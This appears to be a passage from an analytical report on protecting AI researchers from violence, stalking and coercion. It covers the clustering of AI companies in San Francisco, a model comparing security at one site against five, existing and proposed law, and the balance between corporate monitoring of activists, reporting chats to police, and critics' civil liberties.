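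Sharing most know-how seems better than restricting it to a few people. AI companies often risk losing know-how when employees leave, whereas no AI researcher is known to have been kidnapped for what they know. Sharing also gives a state that wants to stop the work less reason to kill any one expert, because others could continue it. The exception would be a short, easily understood secret that gives a company a large lead. Only people who use such a secret in their work should know it.

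Gekker and colleagues recommend applying this "need-to-know" principle rigorously and vetting staff for vulnerability to coercion. They also warn that overly strict personnel rules can slow research, put off talented recruits and create single points of failure. If a company permits only one person to understand part of a training system, it makes that person irreplaceable. A 24-hour delay rule would also slow work, since a team that made 50 sensitive changes a year, each depending on the one before, would spend 50 days waiting. RAND found that, at the top levels, its experts disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

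Ordinary management can spread a good deal of tacit knowledge. Two people can lead a project together, a deputy can manage the next large training run while the usual leader watches, and teams can record the experiments that failed as well as those that worked. Written records, however, are documents that a thief can copy. A lab can test whether the sharing has worked by sending the expert on a month's holiday and seeing which decisions her colleagues put off until she returns.

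The study of scientists who died suggests a limit to these measures. If the lasting loss is a source of ideas, a deputy who has learned every procedure may keep the current project on schedule but not think of the next one. A company can prepare for that loss only by having several people who produce good ideas, and every laboratory is already trying to do this.

Appointing a new leader is easier than getting staff to accept one. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it named two interim chief executives within three days, but staff did not see either appointment as a reason to stay. Employees would probably feel more goodwill towards a successor if their leader had been killed, because they would have no quarrel with the people who made the appointment. A company could make a handover more likely to succeed by choosing a deputy whom staff already trust, giving that person real authority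 beforehand, and making sure the leader and deputy do not always travel together.

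## Does gathering researchers in San Francisco make them safer or more exposed?

Clustering in San Francisco probably makes AI researchers easier to find but cheaper to protect. Whether it makes them safer overall depends mainly on how many people one attacker could harm. No study appears to have measured how clustering affects attacks, and attacks are so rare that a good study would be very hard to do.

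### How concentrated is the industry?

Four of the leading American developers have their headquarters within about an hour's drive of one another: OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco, and Google and Meta further south in the Bay Area. The main developers outside the Bay Area are Google DeepMind in London, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

By mid-2026, 413 AI companies occupied about 8.5 million square feet in San Francisco, a tenth of the city's office space, according to figures from the property firm JLL in CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco Office Inventory*. There were 23 in 2022. AI companies' total space has since grown nearly eightfold and their staff about 18-fold, so the average employee has less than half as much room. The companies of 2022 may simply have rented more than they needed, but a fuller building still puts more people within reach of anyone who gets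 inside.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about a million square feet over two years, making them San Francisco's second- and fourth-largest office tenants (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded*). Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by late September 2026, according to company filings cited in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). At the start of 2026, more than 1,300 of its 2,500 employees worked in the Bay Area (The Real Deal, 2026). If that share has stayed the same, about 2,800 work there now.

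The concentration seems to be increasing. AI companies signed more than half of San Francisco's new office leases in the second quarter of 2026, and CoStar's *AI firms account for most new office leases* (2026) reports that their share had risen every quarter since the start of 2025. Dina's *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (2026) reports that one district of the city accounts for a quarter of the office space AI companies are seeking in the United States. That figure comes from VTS, which sells software to landlords, and companies do not always rent the space they look for.

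All these figures are better measures of office space than of experts, since they don't distinguish space used by leading researchers from space used by accountants. The cluster also extends well beyond the city. CBRE's *AI Boom Drives Office Leasing Surge in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) counts about 21 million square feet of AI leases since 2019 in San Francisco and Silicon Valley together. Hong cites data that put over 40% of the country's open AI jobs in San Francisco, which probably still leaves most of them elsewhere.

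### The case that clustering raises exposure

A company that employs thousands of people in one city cannot hide where they work. Someone who wants to hurt people building AI can find them at the office without knowing any of their names.

Targets are also close together. San Francisco covers less than 47 square miles, and the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, within an hour. If the headquarters had been in another city, its guards would have had much longer to prepare for him. An attacker who travels a long way to San Francisco can also reach many possible victims in one trip.

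The strongest real example is the case of Igor D'iu, whom prosecutors accuse of stalking a technology company's employees for Russia. *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that his assignments allegedly began at coffee shops near the company's office and only later moved to employees' homes. Anyone who sat near the office for long enough would see some of the employees, whereas finding them would have taken far more travel and better information if they had been scattered across the country.

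Frazier worries more about parties than cafés. He imagines an attack on a handful of AI experts at a Bay Area party. Afterward, other experts might stay away from work, leave the field or move to a country that protected them better. There are no known attacks on such parties. But people from several companies attend them, so one attack could kill both a company's experts and the people from rival companies it would have tried to hire to replace them.

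Gathering researchers in San Francisco concentrates wealth as well as knowledge. Hong cites an estimate by the property company Redfin that current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic could hold almost $200 billion in shares after tax, nearly a third of the value of all the housing in the San Francisco metropolitan area. This wealth ought to attract criminals who want money, though CertiK's count of wrench attacks in the United States is still very low. High housing prices also push less wealthy staff out of the city. Hong interviewed a Meta engineer on nearly $200,000 a year who rents outside the city because he could not afford to live there. Researchers' homes are therefore probably more spread out than their offices.

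### The case that clustering lowers exposure

Much of the cost of guarding a building does not depend on how many people are inside. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $176,000 at the median guard's wage in California. If every site needs two such posts, the wages for a single site with 1,000 researchers come to about $350 per researcher. Splitting the same researchers between five sites raises that to about $1,760 each without protecting anyone better.

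A large site can also justify measures that would make little sense for an office of 30 people, such as a separate building like the one Meta gives its superintelligence laboratory. Gathering researchers in one place saves less on the staff who watch cameras and read threats, because one operations centre can serve offices in several cities.

Local police gain experience too. San Francisco's officers and prosecutors have dealt with a lockdown, an alleged attempted murder and several threats against AI companies in about a year, so they should recognise the next serious case sooner than a force that has never had one. Frazier suggests that the government could offer to move an exposed researcher from a rural area to a city with stronger policing. That might help, since D'iu allegedly followed a woman until she reached a police officer, and on a country road she might have had to drive for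 an hour to find one.

Even a large police force can't prevent every attack. Brian Thompson, the health-insurance executive, was killed in New York, which has the country's largest municipal police force.

The argument that being close together helps warnings spread is weaker. Security teams in the same city may know each other and deal with the same detectives, which makes it easier to call someone about a vague worry. But Stop AI's warning about Sam Kirchner could have reached a company in London as fast as one in San Francisco. Being nearby helps more with responding to a warning, such as getting a police officer to the door.

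Companies in the same city are exposed to the same local disruptions. The security guards' strike vote in September 2026 covered both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither could have hired thousands of replacement guards in San Francisco that week.

### One site or five?

A simple model shows where the arguments for and against gathering researchers differ. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and a fixed budget for guards. It can put everyone at one site or 200 people at each of five sites. Either way, it expects the same number of attempted attacks, each on a single site. With five sites, there are fewer guards at each, and half of all attempts succeed.

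Assume first that a successful attacker harms 10% of the people present. At one of the five sites, that is 20 people, so the average harm per attempt is 0.5 × 20 = 10 people. At the single site, a successful attacker would harm 100 people, so the average harm there falls below 10 only if fewer than 10% of attempts succeed, a fifth of the original 50%. For any number of researchers, one site is safer when p₁ < p₅ ÷ 5, where p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds at the single site and p₅ is the chance at each of the five.

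Now assume an attacker can harm only three people, however many are present. The average harm per attempt is 1.5 people with five sites and 3 × p₁ with one, so the single site is safer if it reduces the attacker's chance of success at all.

Many real attacks would fall between these extremes. If harm grew with the square root of the number present, so that four times as many people meant twice as many victims, the single site would have to cut an attack's chance of success to below about 22%.

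| How harm depends on the number present | One site is safer if the chance of success falls from 50% to below |
|---|---|
| Grows in proportion | 10% |
| Grows with the square root | 22% |
| Fixed at a few people | 50% |

#### Could concentrated guarding do that well?

Gathering researchers at a single site might make them safer, because that site would have five times as much to spend on security as a small one. If each barrier stops half of the attackers who reach it, and a small site can afford one barrier while the large site can afford five, an attacker would have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of getting past all five. The single site would then be safer under every assumption in the table.

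But barriers can fail together, as approvals in a multi-party system can. If there is a 10% chance that something defeats all of them at once, such as help from an insider, an attack's chance of success rises to 55% at a small site and 12.8% at the large one. The large site's risk is then slightly more than a fifth of a small site's, so five small sites would now be a little safer against an attack whose harm grows with the number of people present.

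The choice between one site and five may also affect the number of attempts. A famous headquarters could attract more of them than five little-known offices, and if it attracted twice as many, every threshold in the table would halve. But an attacker willing to target any employee can pick the least protected of the five offices, so their average level of security is misleading.

In the model, one disaster that harms 100 people also counts the same as five that harm 20 each. That is reasonable for the victims but not for the company, which can recover from losing 20 people much more easily than from losing everyone who understands a project.

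#### Which assumption fits which danger?

A criminal who wants money fits the fixed assumption well, since he needs only one household. So do a state trying to coerce an employee into giving it access and a stranger fixated on a particular executive. Better guarding helps against all three, but they may have no reason to go near the office, in which case extra guards at its entrance would achieve very little.

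The effect of gathering researchers in one place is harder to judge when an attacker hates the whole industry, because it depends on whom the attacker targets. Someone determined to kill one chief executive threatens that person and anyone nearby. Someone who comes to "kill anyone inside", as the suspect in the Altman case allegedly told guards, is more dangerous in a full building. An employee with a grievance against an entire company could be just as dangerous in that building.

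The proportional assumption best fits an attack by a state that wants to disrupt a laboratory, because a state could bring enough force to harm most of the people at a site. Such an attack is probably the least likely of these dangers in San Francisco, but it is also the one that makes clustering look worst.

### Where the incidents began

Most of the known incidents began with a message or a rumour. Four involved someone who was physically present, of which two began at or near a home, one at an office and one in between:

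| Incident | Where it began | How clustering may have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lockdown, November 2025 | Alleged threat against staff at the offices | Many possible victims together, but one alert could protect them |
| Firebombing, 10 April 2026 | Altman's home, then OpenAI's headquarters | A second target nearby, with guards who could help stop him |
| Gunfire two days later | Near Altman's home | Unclear |
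| Man in Anthropic's lobby, 15 April 2026 | Office | A building he could find, with a guard inside |
| Threat to employees' children, April 2026 | Online | No clear effect |
| Refund threat, June 2026 | A message about coming to the office | An obvious place to threaten |
| Threat to Dario Amodei, August 2026 | Messages to Claude | No clear effect |
| Alleged stalking by D'iu, September 2026 | Cafés near an office, then the road and homes | Employees easy to find, but police close by |
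| Threat to Anthropic's headquarters, November 2026 | A message from South Korea | No clear effect |

The most serious incident gives some support to both sides. The man accused of trying to kill Altman came from Texas, so living among other AI experts did not put Altman near him. Someone willing to travel that far could presumably have gone to Denver or Boston instead. Clustering mattered only after the attack, when a second target was close by. But that target had guards, and police arrested the suspect there. Without a second target nearby, he might have left the city before anyone identified him.

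Older attacks also suggest that spreading people out would not stop a determined attacker who believes in a cause. Theodore Kaczynski's victims worked in several states, and the Mexican group that attacked nanotechnology researchers threatened people at seven universities. Thompson's company was based in Minnesota, but he was killed in New York, where he had gone for a meeting with investors. In April 2026 someone shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis, far from any leading AI laboratory.

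The two companies with the best-documented threats both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so their incidents would cluster there even if location made no difference. The large number of San Francisco incidents in the table therefore doesn't show that the city is dangerous. A fairer test would compare threats per employee at a company's San Francisco offices and at its smaller offices elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI probably already have the records to do this. The test would work only for threats, because there are too few attacks to compare.

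### Working from home

Sending everyone home made sense as a short-term precaution when Anthropic feared a guards' strike, because it left no crowd to attack. In the model, this creates 1,000 sites with one researcher at each, so no single attacker could harm many researchers.

The budget for guarding five offices would not cover guards at 1,000 homes. Divided among those homes, the wages for ten round-the-clock posts, two at each office, come to about $1,760 a year per home. That could pay for an alarm and the removal of personal data from the web, which may be enough for an unknown engineer but not for a famous researcher.

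Permanent remote work also makes coercion easier, because an attacker could force an employee to use the company's systems from home.

### An isolated site

From 1943, the US Army gathered many of the scientists designing the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, on a remote mesa in New Mexico, rather than in a city. They lived with their families behind a guarded fence, and censors read their mail. No enemy agent is known to have attacked any of them there.

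Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos and passed secrets to the Soviet Union without being threatened. A fence keeps strangers away from experts, but it can't stop an expert from choosing to help another country.

An isolated site is also a tempting target for an enemy with bombers. Germany developed the V-2 rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. In August 1943 the British bombed it at night, with the scientists' housing as one of their main targets. They killed Walter Thiel, who led the design of the rocket's engine, but many of the bombs fell on a camp of forced labourers instead, and the rocket programme survived. The British could plan to kill so many scientists in one night only because Germany had housed them together.

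An AI company could not copy Los Alamos today. The wartime scientists accepted living behind a fence because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and they had few other places to do such work. An AI researcher who disliked living at a remote, fenced site could be working for a rival in San Francisco within weeks. Companies can instead restrict the most sensitive work to a guarded room, as RAND recommends, and let people go home afterwards.

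### Several cities, or several buildings

AI companies are already expanding outside San Francisco, though on a smaller scale. Anthropic plans to double its New York staff to 1,000 in 2026, and New York was already its largest office outside San Francisco, according to TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*. OpenAI's British arm averaged only 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026) gives a target of 350 staff for Dublin. OpenAI has also taken a large lease in nearby Silicon Valley, according to Neely's *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south* (2026).

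Staff safety does not seem to be the reason for Anthropic's New York expansion. Its chief commercial officer said the expansion would bring staff closer to the banks, media companies and cultural organisations that use its models (Fortune, 2026). Many of the staff there may therefore be selling and adapting AI systems, in which case the expansion would do little to spread out the researchers whose knowledge is hardest to replace.

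A second research centre in another city would preserve some of a company's know-how if a disaster struck the first. People who must jointly approve sensitive actions could also work far enough apart that no single attacker could reach enough of them to force an approval. But the second centre would need its own guards and its own relationship with the police, and a small new office may have neither for a while. Splitting up teams that work together every day would probably also slow their research.

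The five sites in the model could all be in San Francisco, however. They could share an operations centre, a police force and a team of analysts, and no gunman or fire could reach everyone at once. The company would still have to pay for more guards than at a single site, and a strike could still affect all five. For most companies, this looks like a better compromise than one huge headquarters or scattered small offices. Anthropic already leases more than one building in the city.

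Separate buildings offer little protection when everyone attends the same party, but a company can at least guard the gatherings it hosts. Four guards for six hours would cost less than $500 at the median wage, before the contractor's other costs and profit, which is very little to protect a room full of people their employers call indispensable.

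## What should police and governments do, and what does it cost critics of AI?

Existing criminal law covers almost everything people have allegedly done to AI companies and their staff, so police need good evidence more than new offences. The harder question is how companies and governments should look for dangerous people without treating everyone who opposes AI as dangerous.

### What the law already covers

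Setting fire to a gate is arson whatever the motive, and California's law on threats protects an office's staff even when the threat doesn't name them. Prosecutors can also bring charges when nobody has made a threat or started a fire, as they did against Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of following a technology company's employees. Even without a threat, federal stalking law applies to someone who crosses a state or national border to harass or intimidate a person, or to watch them with that aim, and who causes reasonable fear or serious distress.

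It is also a federal crime to act in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors don't have to show that the agent obtained any secrets, which helps when the evidence is a notebook of addresses.

Minor charges can also help police. Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder whose alleged threats led to OpenAI's lockdown, vanished on the day he was due in court over a blockade of the company's doors. A judge issued a warrant when he failed to appear, according to Techdirt, so police can arrest him without first proving that he threatened anyone.

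The law is weakest against someone who is frightening but has done too little to justify an arrest. California police can still ask a judge to temporarily remove a dangerous person's guns, and an employer can seek a restraining order on behalf of a threatened employee. A judge will want evidence, so a company that withholds it makes an order harder to get.

### California's Researcher Protection Act

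California has already tried a special law to protect researchers. In 2008, after opponents of animal experiments used violence and threats against University of California scientists, Assemblyman Gene Mullin introduced a bill at the university's request. The Assembly passed it 68 to 0, according to UCSF's *California Assembly Passes UC-supported AB 2296, the Researcher Protection Act of 2008* (2008). The American Veterinary Medical Association's *California law strengthens protections for researchers* reports that the governor signed it on 28 September and that it took effect immediately.

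The Act created two misdemeanours in the California Penal Code. *Penal Code section 602.12* prohibits entering a researcher's residential property in order to interfere with their academic freedom. *Section 422.4* (2016) prohibits publishing information about researchers or their immediate families, or where to find them, so that somebody else will use it to commit a violent crime. This second offence carries up to a year in jail.

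The publishing offence is narrow. The publisher must intend another person to use the information imminently, and the information must be likely to produce an imminent crime. Someone who posts a professor's address in the hope that a reader will attack her next year has therefore probably not broken this law. These conditions closely follow the Supreme Court's 1969 test for when a state may punish speech that encourages law-breaking. An earlier draft, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2296* (2008), would have restricted the posting of home addresses online, but legislators revised the bill to answer free-speech objections, according to The Scientist's *Bill for CA animal researchers*.

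The Act also leaves out nearly everyone this report is about. It protects people doing academic research at California's public colleges and accredited non-profit institutions, so it covers a Berkeley professor who studies AI but not an engineer at OpenAI. The legislature could fix that by amending a definition, but this would not have helped in the Altman case. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama of carrying a list of executives' addresses, not of publishing one, and companies that sell addresses do so for money rather than to incite violence.

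There is little evidence that the Act achieved much. The president of a biomedical research association told the Daily Bruin (2008) that researchers could now work without worrying about violence, while some animal rights activists predicted that it would change nothing. There appear to be no publicly reported prosecutions under the Act, which fits the activists' prediction better. It could have deterred people without any prosecutions, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

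An injunction did have a visible effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Animal rights activist convicted of contempt over researcher protests* reports that Pamelyn Ferdin demonstrated near the homes of UCLA researchers and handed out fliers with their addresses and telephone numbers, although the university had won an order against demonstrations there. A prosecutor using the Act would have had to prove that she wanted imminent violence, but under the injunction it was enough that she had knowingly disobeyed a judge. This makes injunctions effective, but they also restrict critics more, because an order like this one forbids peaceful protest as well as violent protest.

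### Frazier's proposals

Kevin Frazier wants the US government to do more for AI experts than enforce the law. His most ambitious proposal is a programme modelled on witness protection, which the US Marshals Service runs. The new programme would offer experts guards and perhaps a move to another city. Frazier doubts that many would accept a new name, and he says the programme must be voluntary because the Constitution limits the government's power over where people live and travel.

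He also suggests subsidising AI companies that protect their staff better. He thinks this would raise far fewer civil-liberties concerns and might lead experts to choose employers partly by how well they protect people. His most modest proposal is a channel for companies to tell the FBI, the Secret Service and the Department of Homeland Security about worrying emails, suspicious events and senior staff's foreign travel.

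The obvious objection to the first two is that taxpayers would be paying to guard the employees of private companies. Frazier calls this a "tricky question" and answers that the benefits to national security and the economy probably exceed the costs. That may be true, but it shows only that somebody should pay. The companies gain the most from keeping their staff alive, and the richest already buy protection, so a subsidy would partly pay for guards they would have hired anyway. According to polls mentioned in The Philadelphia Inquirer, most Americans are also pessimistic about AI, and they might resent paying. Public money is easier to justify when a university researcher has received threats, or when the danger comes from a foreign intelligence service, which private guards can't be expected to investigate.

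Sharing information looks like the best value of the three, because it costs little and a federal agency may know something about a stranger that a company's analysts could never find out. But it would also give the government a detailed record of where certain scientists go and whom they fear. Frazier himself illustrates the danger with the case of the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, on whom the Soviet government had kept a record for 11 years before it arrested him.

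Information that helps the government protect AI researchers could also be used against them. The Department of Homeland Security also controls the border and enforces immigration law, and many AI researchers in America are foreign citizens. A travel plan that would help a bodyguard would also help an official who wanted to question the traveller. Frazier asks for transparency and clear accountability, and suggests consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, but the board had lost its quorum about five months before he wrote, after the White House dismissed three of its members. A firmer safeguard would be a law that lets agencies use this information only to protect the person it concerns.

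### Are AI researchers civilians in a war?

A foreign agent who kills a researcher outside an armed conflict commits murder, and the laws of war do not apply. During an armed conflict, the rule of distinction requires states to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids them to target civilians, but civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities.

It is unclear when a scientist directly participates in hostilities. Frazier notes that the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war treats scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war whom he quotes, considers decisions about direct participation "necessarily contextual". In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance that generally treats weapons design as indirect participation, but the experts the committee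 consulted disagreed about people whose knowledge might decide a war, such as nuclear physicists in the 1940s.

Frazier also says that Hays Parks, a US military lawyer, concluded in a 1989 memorandum that killing civilian scientists in key weapons posts would breach American limits on assassination. That reading is doubtful, because in the same memorandum Parks treats the civilian staff of the wartime atomic bomb project as important enough to have been lawful targets.

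An engineer who adapts a model to choose targets in a current war is much closer to losing civilian protection than one who trains a general model that an army happens to buy. But the same person may do both in a week. Clearer rules might discourage attacks on AI experts, as Frazier hopes, but they could also confirm that some experts are lawful targets. A company that takes military contracts should tell its staff about this possibility before assigning them to the work.

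### Calling AI critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, has urged the Trump administration to designate AI as critical infrastructure, alongside water and electricity, arguing that losing AI systems would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health. Boguslaw counts the group among AI's "boosters", which is a little misleading because it also campaigns to regulate the industry.

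The group's wording covers "systems and assets", so a designation would probably protect a data centre more than a researcher walking home. Boguslaw expects designation to give the leading companies more access to federal intelligence and more influence over what federal agencies regard as a threat. He fears officials would then treat ordinary opponents of AI as extremists or terrorists.

His fear is speculative, but the label can affect local policing. The San Francisco Police Department's *26-053 Reporting Suspicious Activity "See Something Suspicious Say Something Specific* lists pre-identified critical infrastructure among the places of concern for officers writing suspicious-activity reports. A federal designation would not automatically add an AI company's office to the city's list. If it led to that, a protester photographing the entrance could end up in a police report for something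 that attracts no attention outside a bank. The notice requires a trained reviewer to look at reports, which is some protection. Agencies can warn a company about a specific danger without a designation, so protecting staff is a poor reason to ask for one.

### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

In a September 2026 investigation for The American Prospect, Boguslaw accuses Anthropic of building an extensive system for monitoring activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. His main evidence is a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers and a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist.

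The podcast shows that Anthropic follows news of protests near its executives. For example, it rerouted one executive to a hotel's service entrance to avoid a protest. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist quoted by Common Dreams, mocked the company for needing surveillance to find "the ideal service exit". But protests are public events, and the protesters lost only an audience when the executive avoided them.

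The advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism, between crime and attacks by states, among the threats the specialist would "identify, assess, track, and investigate". A specialist who took this literally would investigate people for campaigning. Corporate security staff often use "activism" to mean anything that could disrupt an office, and the wording may only reflect that habit, but the company could have written "illegal or violent activism" if it meant that.

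"Pre-crime" is Boguslaw's term, taken from science fiction about police who arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. It does not appear in any quoted passage from the podcast or the advertisement, though Common Dreams' summary attributes a "pre-crime" approach to the job itself. It is ordinary for the manager to want to be "predictive", since every threat assessor tries to act before an attack. Boguslaw's stronger objection is that Anthropic has reported people to the police without providing evidence of wrongdoing.

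Neither document shows that Anthropic keeps files on peaceful activists or has reported anyone for an opinion, but neither rules it out. The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so Anthropic may legally collect information about lawful protest even where police collecting it would raise constitutional questions.

Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, but the reasons it has given elsewhere all concern safety. Its person-of-interest process is meant to catch escalation, and the advertisement mentions keeping employees ahead of a changing threat. On the podcast, the manager called this approach sensible "for protecting high-value targets in any industry". These are good reasons to watch people who have made threats, but not to watch a campaign.

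### Reporting a chat to the police

The three best-documented cases in which Anthropic reported a user of Claude, its chatbot, went quite differently:

| Case in 2026 | What Anthropic shared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August | Its own account of the danger, without the messages | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Florida, September | The user's statements | Arrest and a felony charge |
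| South Korea, November | The message and information about the user | A visit by armed police, who found nothing and closed the case |

In Florida, investigators wrote that Anthropic's system scans for key phrases and threatening content, and sent the woman's statements to human reviewers because they were so severe. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court case against her began four days after her first alleged threat against a sheriff's office. An intelligence detective from the same office then took over the case. An outside force would have been a better choice, because officers who believe a woman wants to shoot them are badly placed to judge whether she was joking.

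The charge raises the question of whether a chat with Claude falls under Florida's statute, which covers written threats of a mass shooting sent in a way that lets another person see them. The woman says she was using Claude as a diary. If a court decides that a chat counts because the company's reviewers can read it, people in Florida could commit a felony by writing something they never meant any human to see. California's workplace law is harder to break in this way because it has stricter conditions on intent and fear.

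Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 10 September, between the first two cases. It allows Anthropic to give personal data to law enforcement when the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The new policy might explain why the company withheld messages in August and shared them afterwards, though earlier versions may have had similar wording. The words "or to property" allow more disclosure than is needed to protect people.

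The public knows of only a handful of such reports, very few for a product with so many users, but there will probably be more. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for AI companies because they face liability if they stay silent and a crime follows. He expects that as the public comes to hate them more, they will feel pressure to "over-disclose", knowing that some of the people they report should not be targets. A company loses almost nothing by reporting a harmless man, but it makes headlines around the world if it fails to report a future killer, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

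A police response may seriously harm someone who poses no threat. In South Korea, a tactical unit came to the scene over what was apparently a joke, as New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports. Armed visits to people who are angry or unwell sometimes end in death.

When a company reports a message to the police, it should hand over the exact words and the conversation around them. Withholding them to protect the user's privacy can leave the user worse off. In the August case, the police received the user's name and an accusation that he would kill everyone at Anthropic, but not the text that might have shown he was joking.

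### Do warnings of extinction inspire violence?

After the attack on Sam Altman's home, several people in government and the technology industry blamed the way critics talk about AI. A White House adviser accused "doomers" of helping to incite it. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, and Altman wanted everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

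The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the most detailed version of the argument in a Techdirt article about Kirchner, published several months before the attack. She argues that a vulnerable young person comes to believe everyone he loves is about to die, then joins a group that keeps raising the moral stakes, until any sacrifice starts to look small. She quotes Kirchner as saying that criminal records did not matter if everyone would soon be dead, and that OpenAI's executives should face charges for the attempted murder of eight billion people. His co-founder Guido Reichstadter wrote in 2024 that if the world treated AI developers with the caution they deserved, "many would have a bullet put through their head".

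Weiss-Blatt raised the theory before the event, asking in December 2024 whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber. But she is also the main critic in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Sharon Goldman's 2026 Fortune article, so the same argument in both places counts only once.

PauseAI replies that it has always prohibited violence and that Moreno-Gama only posted on a public chat server. Holly Elmore, who leads its separate American counterpart, says she expelled Kirchner and Reichstadter from the movement because they wanted to break the law, even if peacefully. She told Fortune that critics were smearing her group by connecting it to the attack.

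Stop AI answered that Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum months earlier, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" It said he stopped posting after someone replied with a firm yes. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, said that its work gives people "something other than violence to do". She may be right, but the exchange can also support the opposite view, since a man who was thinking about violence sought out people who shared his fears. The ban on violent talk kept the forum peaceful and also meant that nobody there found out what he was thinking.

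Others think the industry should examine its own language. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, asks who inflamed the debate in the first place. Dario Amodei has denied that warnings by AI leaders are the main reason the public dislikes AI, and blames a general distrust of companies and governments. He was talking about public opinion, not violence, but if warnings explain little of the public's dislike, it would be odd to assume that they explain most of the violence.

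#### What the suspects' writings can prove

The police say that Moreno-Gama was carrying a document about "our impending extinction". It allegedly says that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). A post on PauseAI's server the previous December read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." If he wrote both, they are good evidence of what he believed, and the document is also good evidence that he intended serious violence.

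The writings of the man accused of attacking Altman are weak evidence that warnings about AI made him violent. Almost anyone who attacks an AI executive will have something against AI, so investigators would expect to find writings like these whether or not the warnings cause violence. A man in an acute mental health crisis, as his lawyer describes him, might have attacked someone else for another reason if he had never heard of AI. The writings do help explain why he allegedly chose Altman. Kirchner's statements are even weaker evidence, because nobody knows whether he ever tried to hurt anyone at an AI company.

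A study that followed many people over time would give better evidence of whether those who come to believe AI will cause human extinction grow more accepting of violence than similar people who do not. Nobody appears to have done such a study.

Without waiting for such a study, campaigners can stop calling a company's work attempted murder, as Stop AI did. Readers can easily infer a right to use force from that accusation, because most people think it is permissible to stop a murderer. Reichstadter came close to stating that inference in his remark about bullets. Campaigners can still warn that AI may kill everyone, a forecast many experts share. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against treating groups that want a pause as violent extremists, and argues that ignoring their concerns breeds resentment.

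### Telling a dangerous person from a critic

A monitoring programme should be able to pass some fairly simple tests:

- **The same conduct from someone with no opinion about AI would open a file.** A man who asks about an executive's movements belongs in one whether he fears extinction or wants a refund. A woman who speaks at a rally does not.
- Information about a protest covers the place, the time and any sign of violence, but not the names of those attending, and the company deletes it soon afterwards.
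- An analyst must write down what the person did that suggests movement towards violence. "Opposes the company" is not an answer.
- Every file has a review date, and closes if nothing new has happened.
- Reports to the police include the original words, their context and any reason to doubt the threat.
- Somebody outside the security team checks a sample of files and publishes how many people the company tracked, how many it reported and how many of those faced charges.

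Anthropic's handling of the protest at the hotel would probably pass the first two tests. Its advertisement fails the third as written, its report to San Francisco police failed the fifth, and it has published nothing that would satisfy the last. An attacker could not tell from a yearly total whether he was included in it, which answers the objection companies may raise that publishing totals would help attackers.

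Restraint also helps security. The clearest early warning in any of these cases came from Stop AI's own members. Activists who think a company keeps files on them will be much less willing to pass on such a warning.
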